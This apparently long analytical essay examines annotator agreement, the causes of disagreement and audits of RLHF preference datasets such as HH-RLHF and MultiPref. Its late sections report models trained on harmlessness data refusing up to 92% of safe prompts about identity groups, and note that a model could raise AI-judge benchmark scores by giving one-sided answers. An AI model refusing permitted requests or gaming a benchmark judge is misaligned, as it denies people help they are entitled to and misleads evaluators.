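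Part of this was a real improvement, because the early instructions were vague and workers can't apply a standard that nobody has explained. But the higher figure shows only that they had learned to apply the researchers' standard, which was sometimes odd. For example, one reply discussed in the guidelines answers the question "What happened on January 6th?" by describing a Ukrainian presidential election in 2021. The reply is false, but the guidelines class it as safe because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. Two workers who follow this rule will agree perfectly, but their label will still mislead a developer who takes "safe" to mean "fit to show a user".

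Ji and colleagues said they did not require 100% agreement partly because doing so could import their own biases. A 90% threshold reduces that risk but does not remove it, since a worker who often disagrees with the researchers for good reasons will still fail.

The high agreement also doesn't seem to have extended to preferences. If two workers each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no labels, they must match each other on at least 80%. In the larger release, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless and 62.39% on which was more helpful. The 90% therefore probably describes the safety labels. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is about 0.63 for safety, 0.22 for harmlessness preferences and 0.25 for helpfulness preferences. Someone who trains a reward model on BeaverTails uses the preferences,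 so the batch checks provide little reassurance about the data they rely on.

### High consensus with a low alpha

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows how far two measures of agreement can diverge on the same answers. Its researchers tested whether language models could appraise medical papers as well as specialists, using 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in humans. Three experts from a group of seven clinicians and scientists assessed each paper. At least two of the three gave the same answer on 310 of 336 multiple-choice judgements (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha for these questions was 0.34.

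The 92% is high largely because it requires only "at least two of the three" to agree. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree. Some questions in this study had four options: a paper could support a criterion for causing cancer, refute it, leave it uncertain or not examine it. If three people choose among four options at random, at least two will match 62.5% of the time. Matches are even more common when one option is popular. If each person picks that option 80% of the time and divides the other 20% evenly among the remaining three, at least two will match 93% of the time.

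It is fairer to start with how often any two experts agreed. The study's summary statistics imply that they did so on between 64% and 81% of the judgements, before any correction for chance.

The researchers set alpha aside, arguing that with only three experts per judgement, a single differing answer had a large effect on the statistic and obscured the broader trend. They instead used the average share of matching pairs, without correcting for chance, and concluded that the experts agreed strongly. They had some grounds for leniency, because the experts reached directly opposite conclusions in only four of the 336 cases, while an alpha for unordered categories counts "uncertain" against "refuted" as a full disagreement.

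Alpha and kappa can also be low when people judge well but nearly every item has the same correct answer. Suppose two annotators are each right 95% of the time and err independently, so that they agree on 90.5% of items. If half of the items are safe, their kappa is 0.81. If 95% of the items are safe, they still agree on 90.5%, but their kappa falls to 0.45, because unsafe items are so rare that half of the items each annotator flags are false alarms.

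The alpha of 0.34 shows that the experts' answers are a weaker test for AI models than the 92% suggests, though it doesn't show that the experts were careless. If one option is much more common than the others, a model that always chooses it will often match the experts without reading the paper. The researchers' measure of matching pairs would give that model full credit for each match, while a chance-corrected measure would give it almost none.

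Across the whole questionnaire, the four AI models in the study also agreed with one another more than the experts did. The models may have been more accurate, or similar training may have led them to make similar mistakes. Caban recommends that evaluators using several AI judges choose them from at least two developers, since judges from a single model family can inflate agreement.

### What researchers report

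Readers often can't make any of these corrections because papers don't report the figures they need. Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 and sorted them by how they reported agreement between raters, whether people or AI judges. Most of the papers were about evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), and some were about safety and RLHF annotation.

| What the paper reported | Papers |
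|---|---|
| No recognised agreement statistic | 26 |
| A chance-corrected statistic that didn't fit the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable statistic, incompletely reported | 2 |
| A suitable statistic, with a threshold and reasons | 11 |

Caban's headline count is 26 papers that report no chance-corrected statistic, but five more report only percent agreement, which brings the total to 31 of 55. InstructGPT is one of those five. Caban objects that readers can't interpret raw agreement without knowing the chance baseline. This matters less for InstructGPT than for most papers, because readers can assume a baseline of 50% for a choice between two answers. The objection is much stronger for safety labels, where the baseline depends on how many answers were unsafe.

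Five of the papers with unsuitable statistics measured agreement on an ordered scale with a form of kappa that treats every mismatch alike. This causes the problem in the example with scores of 2, 4 and 6. Four others calculated agreement between repeated runs of a single model, which measures the model's consistency but does not show whether a second judge would reach the same verdict.

Several of the 26 papers with no agreement statistic describe tests that a fixed program scores, so there is no second rater. The program will always give the same answer the same score, even when that score is wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" and would therefore accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

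Caban classes 44 of the 55 papers, or 80%, as falling short. He chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so this isn't an estimate for the field, and still less for preference datasets. Five of the papers involved no rating, so they had no agreement to report. Without those five, the figure is 78%.

The classification also depends partly on judgement. Caban and three language models coded the papers independently. The four coders reached an alpha of 0.834 on which statistic a paper reported, but only 0.549 on whether the paper had used it correctly. The second figure is below the 0.67 that Caban sets as a minimum even for exploratory work, and the coders' estimates of the failure rate ranged from 61% to 84%. The models also had to quote the sentence supporting each of their codes, and between 8% and 10% of those quotations don't appear in the papers.

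## Why annotators disagree

An agreement figure doesn't show why two annotators chose differently. One of them may have misread an answer, or the prompt may have had two sensible meanings. They may have understood the instructions differently or wanted different things. One of them may have had no real preference and picked an answer because the form required it. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a preference dataset records all of them as one vote for A and one for B.

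### Five causes and how to test for them

A slip is a label that the annotator would withdraw on a second look. PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, includes a reply that merely repeats the user's question about when the world will end. One annotator rated it 1 out of 100 one time and 47 another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Position* that she didn't read the reply when she gave it 47. To detect slips, a developer can show annotators their labels again and ask whether they stand by them.

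An underspecified task leaves out a detail the answer depends on. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to show how a single label can discard a defensible answer. Researchers can test for underspecification by adding the missing detail to the prompt and seeing whether the disagreement disappears.

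Annotators may also interpret a word such as "helpful" or "better" differently. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply recommends seeing a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while another says he is surely healthy and needs sleep. Two annotators might agree on which reply is more careful and which is more soothing, but disagree about which quality "better" refers to. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each annotator will apply her own interpretation consistently. Researchers can test for it by defining the word and having both annotators label the pair again. Agreement on BeaverTails rose partly because its researchers explained what they meant by "harmless".

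Clear instructions do not remove differences in taste or values. The MultiPref dataset includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and some people prefer the thorough answer while others prefer the short one. If this disagreement reflects taste, each annotator should choose the same answer when she sees the pair again or in the reverse order, and she should favor the same length when she judges other long and short answers.

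Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference. One person in PRISM saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly when they were asked the same questions months apart.

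In milder cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Another PRISM annotator gave the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. To distinguish a slip from a missing preference, researchers can repeat the question after the annotator has had time to forget it, and vary its wording. An annotator who slipped should settle on one answer once she looks carefully, while one with no preference will keep changing hers.

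### What the disputed answers look like

Most preference datasets publish one combined label per pair, so nobody outside the project can examine the disagreements. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two datasets from their creators. Four people had judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side thought their choice was significantly better.

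The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can belong to several.

| What the annotators may have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
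| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. The three researchers who sorted the disagreements by cause also agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of about 0.59.

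A larger problem is that almost any two answers differ in length or format. If an annotator misreads a long answer and picks the short one, the pair will probably be counted as a disagreement about length, because the categories cover errors in the answers but not errors by the annotators. Showing that length causes disagreement would also require knowing how often the answers differ in length when annotators agree. The table is still useful as a list of what a developer's instructions need to address. If annotators don't know whether to reward detail, some apparent differences in taste may be different interpretations of the task.

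Buyl and colleagues asked when a set of written principles would settle the choice between two answers. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from a safety dataset made at Peking University. On roughly 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so an annotator had to decide which principle mattered more. On the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or only one answer had any principle in its favour.

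Even when the principles favored the same response, the human label in HH-RLHF favored the other one 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the general preference labels in the Peking dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. Some are probably slips, but Anthropic's crowdworkers were following their own idea of harm, and GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles. The 28.9% figure therefore can't serve as a rate of label error, because the workers never had these principles as a standard to follow.

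### Asking the same person twice

To separate taste from indecision, a developer needs to know whether each annotator rates consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in PRISM where one annotator had rated near-identical prompts and their answers at least 15 points apart. The prompt, answer and model were exactly the same in only 44 of these cases. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement artefacts such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled attitude.

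These numbers don't show how common each cause is in PRISM. The researchers chose the cases because the scores differed, so annotators with stable preferences could not appear among them. The researchers also had to judge whether the content could support a preference. For example, one annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude, but a scoring mistake on one of the two occasions would produce the same scores.

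In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared the ratings a person gave to two prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent, the ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of the comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

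Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points. Their detailed results support smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, who rated prompts as less harmful. If the halves are equal in size, the overall mean lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

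The researchers counted flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, the two counts add up to about the 18.6% in the abstract, but removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 11% of prompts. Some of these prompts were probably close calls that would flip with any change of annotators, so a fair test would also remove a random half and compare the number of flips.

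The researchers also defined "inconsistent" in an unusual way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread of random selections of the same person's ratings. Someone who gives 10 to a mild privacy prompt and 90 to a severe one will have a wide spread even if both ratings are sensible. Lenient people who give high ratings only to the worst requests may therefore look inconsistent because of their values. Removing them would make the remaining panel stricter without necessarily making it more reliable.

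Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether personal characteristics predicted inconsistency. Race, sex, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of it, so a developer can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting from particular groups.

Background can still predict what people prefer. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians by Merdeka Center, a polling organisation. Respondents were almost evenly split nationally, with 49% supporting keeping ethnic privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% preferring equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment.

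### Ratings against rankings

The form of the question can also affect the label. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. They then converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4. They report that the two methods gave different results in about 60% of comparisons, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

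Most disagreements between the two methods involved a tie. In 45% of the 500 human comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when two answers both earn a 5 but one is slightly better. The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons and the same result in the rest.

People can also disagree with each other when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same scoring, the ratings and rankings agree about 63% of the time, so changing the question caused about as much disagreement as changing the person who answered it.

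Annotators sometimes judged an answer differently depending on whether they scored it or compared it with another. They preferred one densely written answer in a direct comparison, but marked it down when scoring because it was dense and seemed not to follow the instructions. The format also affected which model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these answers directly with those of a reference model, the ranking-trained version won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained version 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the rating-trained version was slightly ahead.

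### What averaging hides

Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer, A, and 40% always prefer a long one, B. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula has to fit both groups with a single score for each answer. If p is its predicted probability that A wins, the average penalty is

−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 0.6, which requires a score gap of

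ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Suppose instead that every annotator wavers, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. The labels have the same proportions, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41.

A model that always gives A will satisfy people 60% of the time in both cases. But if the population is divided, the model could do better by learning or asking who likes short answers, and might satisfy everyone. Asking in advance doesn't help if people waver at random.

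Training then amplifies the majority's preference, as it does with sycophancy. With β = 0.2, a model that starts out giving A and B equally often will give A about 88% of the time after training, so the 40% who prefer B will rarely get it. Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. With five annotators per pair, the majority will choose A about 68% of the time, which raises the score gap from 0.41 to 0.77.

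A 60/40 split between two responses can arise because annotators have different but stable preferences, or because each annotator wavers and picks the more popular response 60% of the time. Two annotators chosen at random will agree 52% of the time in both cases (0.6² + 0.4²), so their agreement rate can't distinguish the two. If each person labels the pair twice, annotators with stable preferences will give the same answer every time, while those who waver will do so only 52% of the time. This comparison is possible only if the dataset identifies each annotator and includes repeated items.

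### The case for treating disagreement as noise

Developers have practical reasons to treat disagreement as noise. Accidental errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, and collecting a few extra votes per pair costs less than investigating every dispute. A single model also can't satisfy every annotator when their preferences conflict. But simply counting votes gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one, and treating a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one hides how uncertain the label is.

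*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The method assumes that each pair has one hidden "true preference" (A, B or a tie). It first infers these preferences from the labels, then estimates how often each annotator reports them correctly. It uses those estimates to improve the inferred preferences, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Annotators whose labels usually match the inferred preferences get more weight.

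The method also gives disputed pairs slightly less influence in training. If annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote receives a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote about 0.51. The method has a larger effect on which pairs remain in the training data. It raises the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties, which are left out of training, from 12% to 29%.

The results are mostly positive but uneven. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, directly on the MultiPref labels, their method raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The gains were often largest with a training method that had failed badly on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, the Llama model's raw win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it had scored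 before any preference training.

Both benchmarks use AI judges, so the results don't show whether users with minority tastes are better off. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref response pairs on which annotators disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. A model could therefore improve its score on such a benchmark by giving more one-sided responses where people disagree.

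The assumption of one true preference also makes minority taste look like unreliability. Suppose every pair in a dataset sets a short answer against a long one, and most annotators prefer the short one. The method will infer that short answers are truly better. An annotator who always picks the long answer will then seem to be wrong every time, and the method may even count her vote for a long answer as evidence for the short one. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference need not be objectively correct, but this doesn't change the calculation.

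### The case for keeping it

The alternative is to train on every annotator's label and have the reward model predict how much people will differ. Zhang and colleagues call this a distributional reward model. One version gives each answer an average score and a variance instead of a single score. The difference between two answers' scores is then also a distribution, which the researchers divide into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference.

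Two pairs of answers can both have an average difference of 0 but produce different amounts of disagreement. If individual differences for one pair follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of annotators will call the answers equal. If the standard deviation for the other pair is 3, only 13% will, and 62% will have a strong preference, half for each answer. A standard reward model would predict that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred in both pairs.

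On held-out data, the distributional models predicted which answer annotators preferred about as accurately as standard reward models did. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well each model could tell strongly disputed pairs from pairs on which people agreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, while their distributional models scored 0.58 to 0.65. Even the best model would therefore rank a disputed pair above an agreed one only about 65% of the time.

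The researchers found problems in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. They used a distributional model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these cases, some models complied with a request that others refused, and the judge always preferred the model that complied. A model designed to refuse whenever a reasonable person would object will therefore lose points for refusing.

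But high variance alone doesn't show why labels vary. Noise, such as the swings from 10 to 100 over a greeting, can also produce it, and a developer could mistake that noise for a diversity of values and preserve it.

Chua and colleagues go further and argue that picking a single winner can hide other answers that most people accept. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to local questions as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more people. However, participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have given a similar figure, about 80%. The result shows that people often find several answers good enough, which a forced choice conceals, but it doesn't show that the accepted answers reflect different cultural viewpoints.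 The participants' written reasons suggest that some do.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

Treating disagreement as noise works when annotators make mistakes, and keeping it as information works when they differ in taste or values. Neither approach is enough for other causes, such as unclear instructions. If half the annotators think "helpful" means accurate and half think it means kind, collecting more votes won't clarify the instructions, and in a distributional reward model the confusion will look like a real difference in preferences.

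| Cause | Suitable treatment | What the dataset must record |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Correct it, or outvote it | Annotator IDs, all individual labels and some repeated items |
| Underspecified task | Rewrite the prompt, or train the model to ask or to cover both meanings | The full context, and an option to mark the prompt as unclear |
| Different reading of a word | Define the word and collect new labels | The exact instructions, annotators' reasons and separate ratings for each criterion |
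| Taste or values | Keep the individual labels and model the differences | Annotator IDs, repeated items and relevant background |
| No settled preference | Exclude the label or give it little weight | Repeats in separate sessions, reworded and reordered versions, and a "no preference" option |

When annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer still has to decide what the model should do, even if the dataset keeps every label. A chatbot can ask each user whether she wants a short answer, but a developer may want the same policy on dangerous requests for everyone. The developer may then follow the majority or side with a more cautious minority. With the individual labels, the developer can at least see how large that minority is and choose deliberately.

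Checking whether annotators give the same answer twice is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that each person sees 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of a project with 10,000 labels. For two-way choices, 20 repeats are usually enough to identify someone who guesses, but too few to rank careful annotators, because a person who truly repeats her choice 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90%.

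Differences in how annotators interpret the criteria are harder to find because they persist when annotators repeat the task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria and running statistical checks for questions that work differently across groups. They reserve this for datasets that many people will rely on, since the full set of checks roughly doubles the cost of annotation.

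Developers can't easily add information about annotators later. HelpSteer2's published labels don't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one person. They found systematic differences between the positions. But a low score for a position can't show whether one annotator was careless, several people with different tastes shared the position, or one annotator consistently interpreted "helpful" differently from the others.

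## Why audits of the same dataset give different answers

Audits of HH-RLHF have produced results that look hard to reconcile. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) judged over 40% of a small sample of preferred answers incorrect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 39% of the dataset is noisy. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found that only 11.8% of the answers preferred as harmless were acceptable.

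The 40% and the 39% are close only by coincidence. Góral and colleagues compared answers with the truth, Pan and colleagues compared labels with a classifier's predictions, and Chehbouni and colleagues compared answers with what a harmless reply should look like. None of them measured how often annotators picked the worse of two answers, which is what most readers would take "label error" to mean.

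### Checking the preferred answers for accuracy

Fact-checking needs questions with a right answer, so Góral and colleagues checked only mathematical conversations. They used GPT-4o to find them, drew 50 at random, and had three annotators mark an example as incorrect if the preferred answer was inaccurate. With only 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The error rate in mathematics is also a poor guide to the rest of the dataset, because many of the helpfulness conversations are about food, and the models that wrote the answers were probably worse at mathematics than at questions about cooking.

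The paper prints three of the flawed examples. In the first, a user asks for the square root of 9. The preferred reply is "Is that 3.16" and the rejected one is the correct answer, "3". In the second, the user wants to solve 23z + 3 = 10. The correct answer is about 0.30, the preferred answer is 0.7, and the rejected one is 2.6, so the annotator picked the closer of two wrong answers. In the third, neither conversation gives the sum of 27 and 10. If the annotator's job was to pick the better answer, only the square root example is a clear label error.

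Even flawless annotators could produce a figure of 40%. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability w, independently of the other, and the annotator always picks a right answer if there is one. The preferred answer is then wrong only when both answers are:

share of preferred answers that are wrong = w²

If 40% of the preferred answers are wrong, the annotators could have made no mistakes while the models got about 63% of the questions wrong. The annotators could also have guessed while the models got 40% wrong. Checking the rejected answers would distinguish the two cases, because about 86% of them would be wrong if the annotators were flawless, but only 40% if they guessed. Góral and colleagues give an error rate only for the preferred answers.

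They suspect that annotators tend to choose from the options given, even when none is right. To test this, they had 50 volunteers answer 30 sums, three of which had no correct option. The volunteers could type in their own answer, but 14 of them reportedly caught none of the three, though the paper's counts for this test are not all consistent. The parallel with HH-RLHF is loose because Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick one of two replies, so choosing the less bad one was following the task correctly.

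Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, took a more direct approach: they had people judge part of HH-RLHF again, and found plain mistakes. In one example, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The preferred reply talks about more board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking.

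But much of what looked unreliable had other causes. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds (how bad a flaw has to be before it matters), 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. These percentages don't show that mistakes are rare in the dataset, because the new annotators would usually agree about a plain mistake, so few would appear in a sample of disagreements.

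The researchers also looked at pairs in which the new annotators considered both answers bad. Both answers gave harmful advice in 39% of these pairs, and both contained false or irrelevant content in 36%. The original workers could not reject both answers, so they had to choose at random or go by some minor detail, and reversing their choice would not make the label more reliable.

### Letting other models judge the labels

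Human re-annotation is slow, so most large audits use models. The simplest method takes a reward model trained elsewhere and counts a vote against the label whenever the model scores the rejected answer higher. Yeh and colleagues proposed using a committee of public reward models. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built one from six models that scored well on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. They tried disputing every label that more than half of the committee voted against, and disputing only those that all six models voted against.

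As with human annotators, adding another reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of the six is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, at least four of them will wrongly reject a correct label only 1.7% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the committee will reject 20% of correct labels, and requiring a unanimous vote won't help. Reward models are often trained on similar data, sometimes on HH-RLHF itself, so they may well share a bias toward longer or more confident responses. A committee with that bias would uphold the labels where annotators were swayed by length or tone and dispute some of the labels where they weren't.

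An audit's result also depends on which reward model it uses. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested ten reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF. On one set of helpfulness pairs, Starling-34B matched 80% of the labels and Beaver-7B matched 25%. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a labeling error would conclude that 20% of these labels are wrong using Starling-34B, but 75% using Beaver-7B. Random guessing would match about half the labels, so Beaver-7B's choices must follow some consistent standard that conflicts with them.

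The cleaned version uses its own standard, GPT-4's judgment. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the better answer in each pair four times, ignoring the original label. They kept a pair if GPT-4 gave the same verdict at least three times and discarded it as vague if the verdicts split evenly. They also removed pairs with an empty answer, two identical answers or a toxic preferred answer. Repeating the question tests whether GPT-4 is consistent, but not whether it is right. A reward model trained on GPT-4's verdicts would do well on this test set whether or not people agreed with them.

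Pan and colleagues got their 39% using Cleanlab rather than outside reward models. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that finds labels that don't fit the dataset's own patterns. A classifier learns from part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. Cleanlab then flags an item if the classifier gives a different label a high enough probability, compared with its usual confidence. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples.

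That total is almost exactly twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons Anthropic collected, and Pan and colleagues define a sample as one prompt with one answer. Each comparison therefore probably became two samples, with the preferred answer labelled good and the rejected one labelled bad. This changes the label's meaning from "better than the other answer" to "good". When both answers are terrible, an annotator who correctly picks the less bad one produces a sample that labels a terrible answer good.

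To see how large this effect could be, suppose annotators always pick the better answer, and a perfect classifier calls an answer good if its quality is above the median. If the two answers' quality is unrelated, both will fall below the median in a quarter of pairs, and the preferred one will look mislabelled. In another quarter, both will be above the median, and the rejected one will look mislabelled. So 25% of the labels will contradict the classifier, though no annotator made a mistake. Answers to the same prompt are usually similar in quality, because some prompts are harder than others. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers' quality, the share rises to a third.

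The estimates for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. All three include ratings of individual answers, so nobody had to turn a comparison into two absolute labels. Pan and colleagues treat these datasets as reliable truth in their experiments because the rates are low. But a low rate shows only that the labels are predictable, which can also happen when annotators make the same mistakes.

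### What "harmless" came to mean

Chehbouni and colleagues read the data instead of scoring the labels. They used 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to develop categories, then sorted 4,200 randomly chosen conversations from the roughly 42,000 preferred ones into these categories.

| What the preferred answer does | Share |
|---|---|
| Declines on grounds of safety, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
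| Fails to respond properly, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Goes along with the harmful request, or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority | 43.7% |

A worker who preferred an answer from the last row may have labelled the pair correctly, since the rejected answer could have been worse. The problem arises when a developer reads "less harmful than the alternative" as "harmless". Perfect labels would not prevent that, because a pair of harmful answers doesn't include a good one.

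The prompts in the "harmless" data also vary widely in seriousness. Some workers asked the model about violent crimes, while others asked what it would write with alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward. The dataset doesn't record how serious each request is, so a training method that treats all pairs alike gives trivial and serious requests equal weight.

The 11.8% figure depends on how Chehbouni and colleagues defined their categories. They read each conversation once, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. They also counted replies that asked for more information as unhelpful, though asking can be a sensible response to an odd request. A more lenient reader would probably accept more of the answers, but would be unlikely to accept a majority, since 43.7% were harmful.

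### Training on the data

The last kind of audit trains a model on the dataset and tests how it behaves. Chehbouni and colleagues used three small, older models without extensive safety training, so that any new caution would come from HH-RLHF. They trained two versions of each model on the labels themselves, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). One version was trained on only the helpfulness data and the other on the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal excessive caution.

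| Base model | Refusals of unsafe prompts, helpfulness data only | Full dataset | Refusals of safe prompts, helpfulness data only | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly changed the models' behaviour, but some of the apparent gain in safety may come from the models being confused. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but the trained models also apologised for not understanding. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data. The researchers connect this to the many preferred answers in which the model had failed to respond properly.

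Training also revealed a fault that checking individual labels would have missed. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". When the researchers removed all prompts containing any of 50 identity terms and retrained GPT-2, it refused 23.2% of safe prompts overall, down from 33.7%. But it also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia, after the same change, refused slightly more safe ones, so the identity terms explain only part of the overcaution.

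To test the labels, Yeh and Li applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each result, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate "gold" reward model. If the labels that a committee disputes are backwards, reversing them should work at least as well as removing them, because it keeps more data.

| Treatment of disputed labels | Score on HH-RLHF | Score on PKU-SafeRLHF |
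|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 6.32 |
| Remove those a majority disputes | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Reverse those a majority disputes | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Remove those all six dispute | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| Reverse those all six dispute | 6.84 | 3.20 |

On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels that all six models disputed worked better than removing them, but this was not true of the larger group that a majority disputed. This suggests that the unanimously disputed labels there are often backwards by the gold model's standard, while those that split the models include more close calls. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the unanimously disputed labels nearly halved the score, but removing them along with others raised it by a third, so something other than label quality must be affecting these scores.

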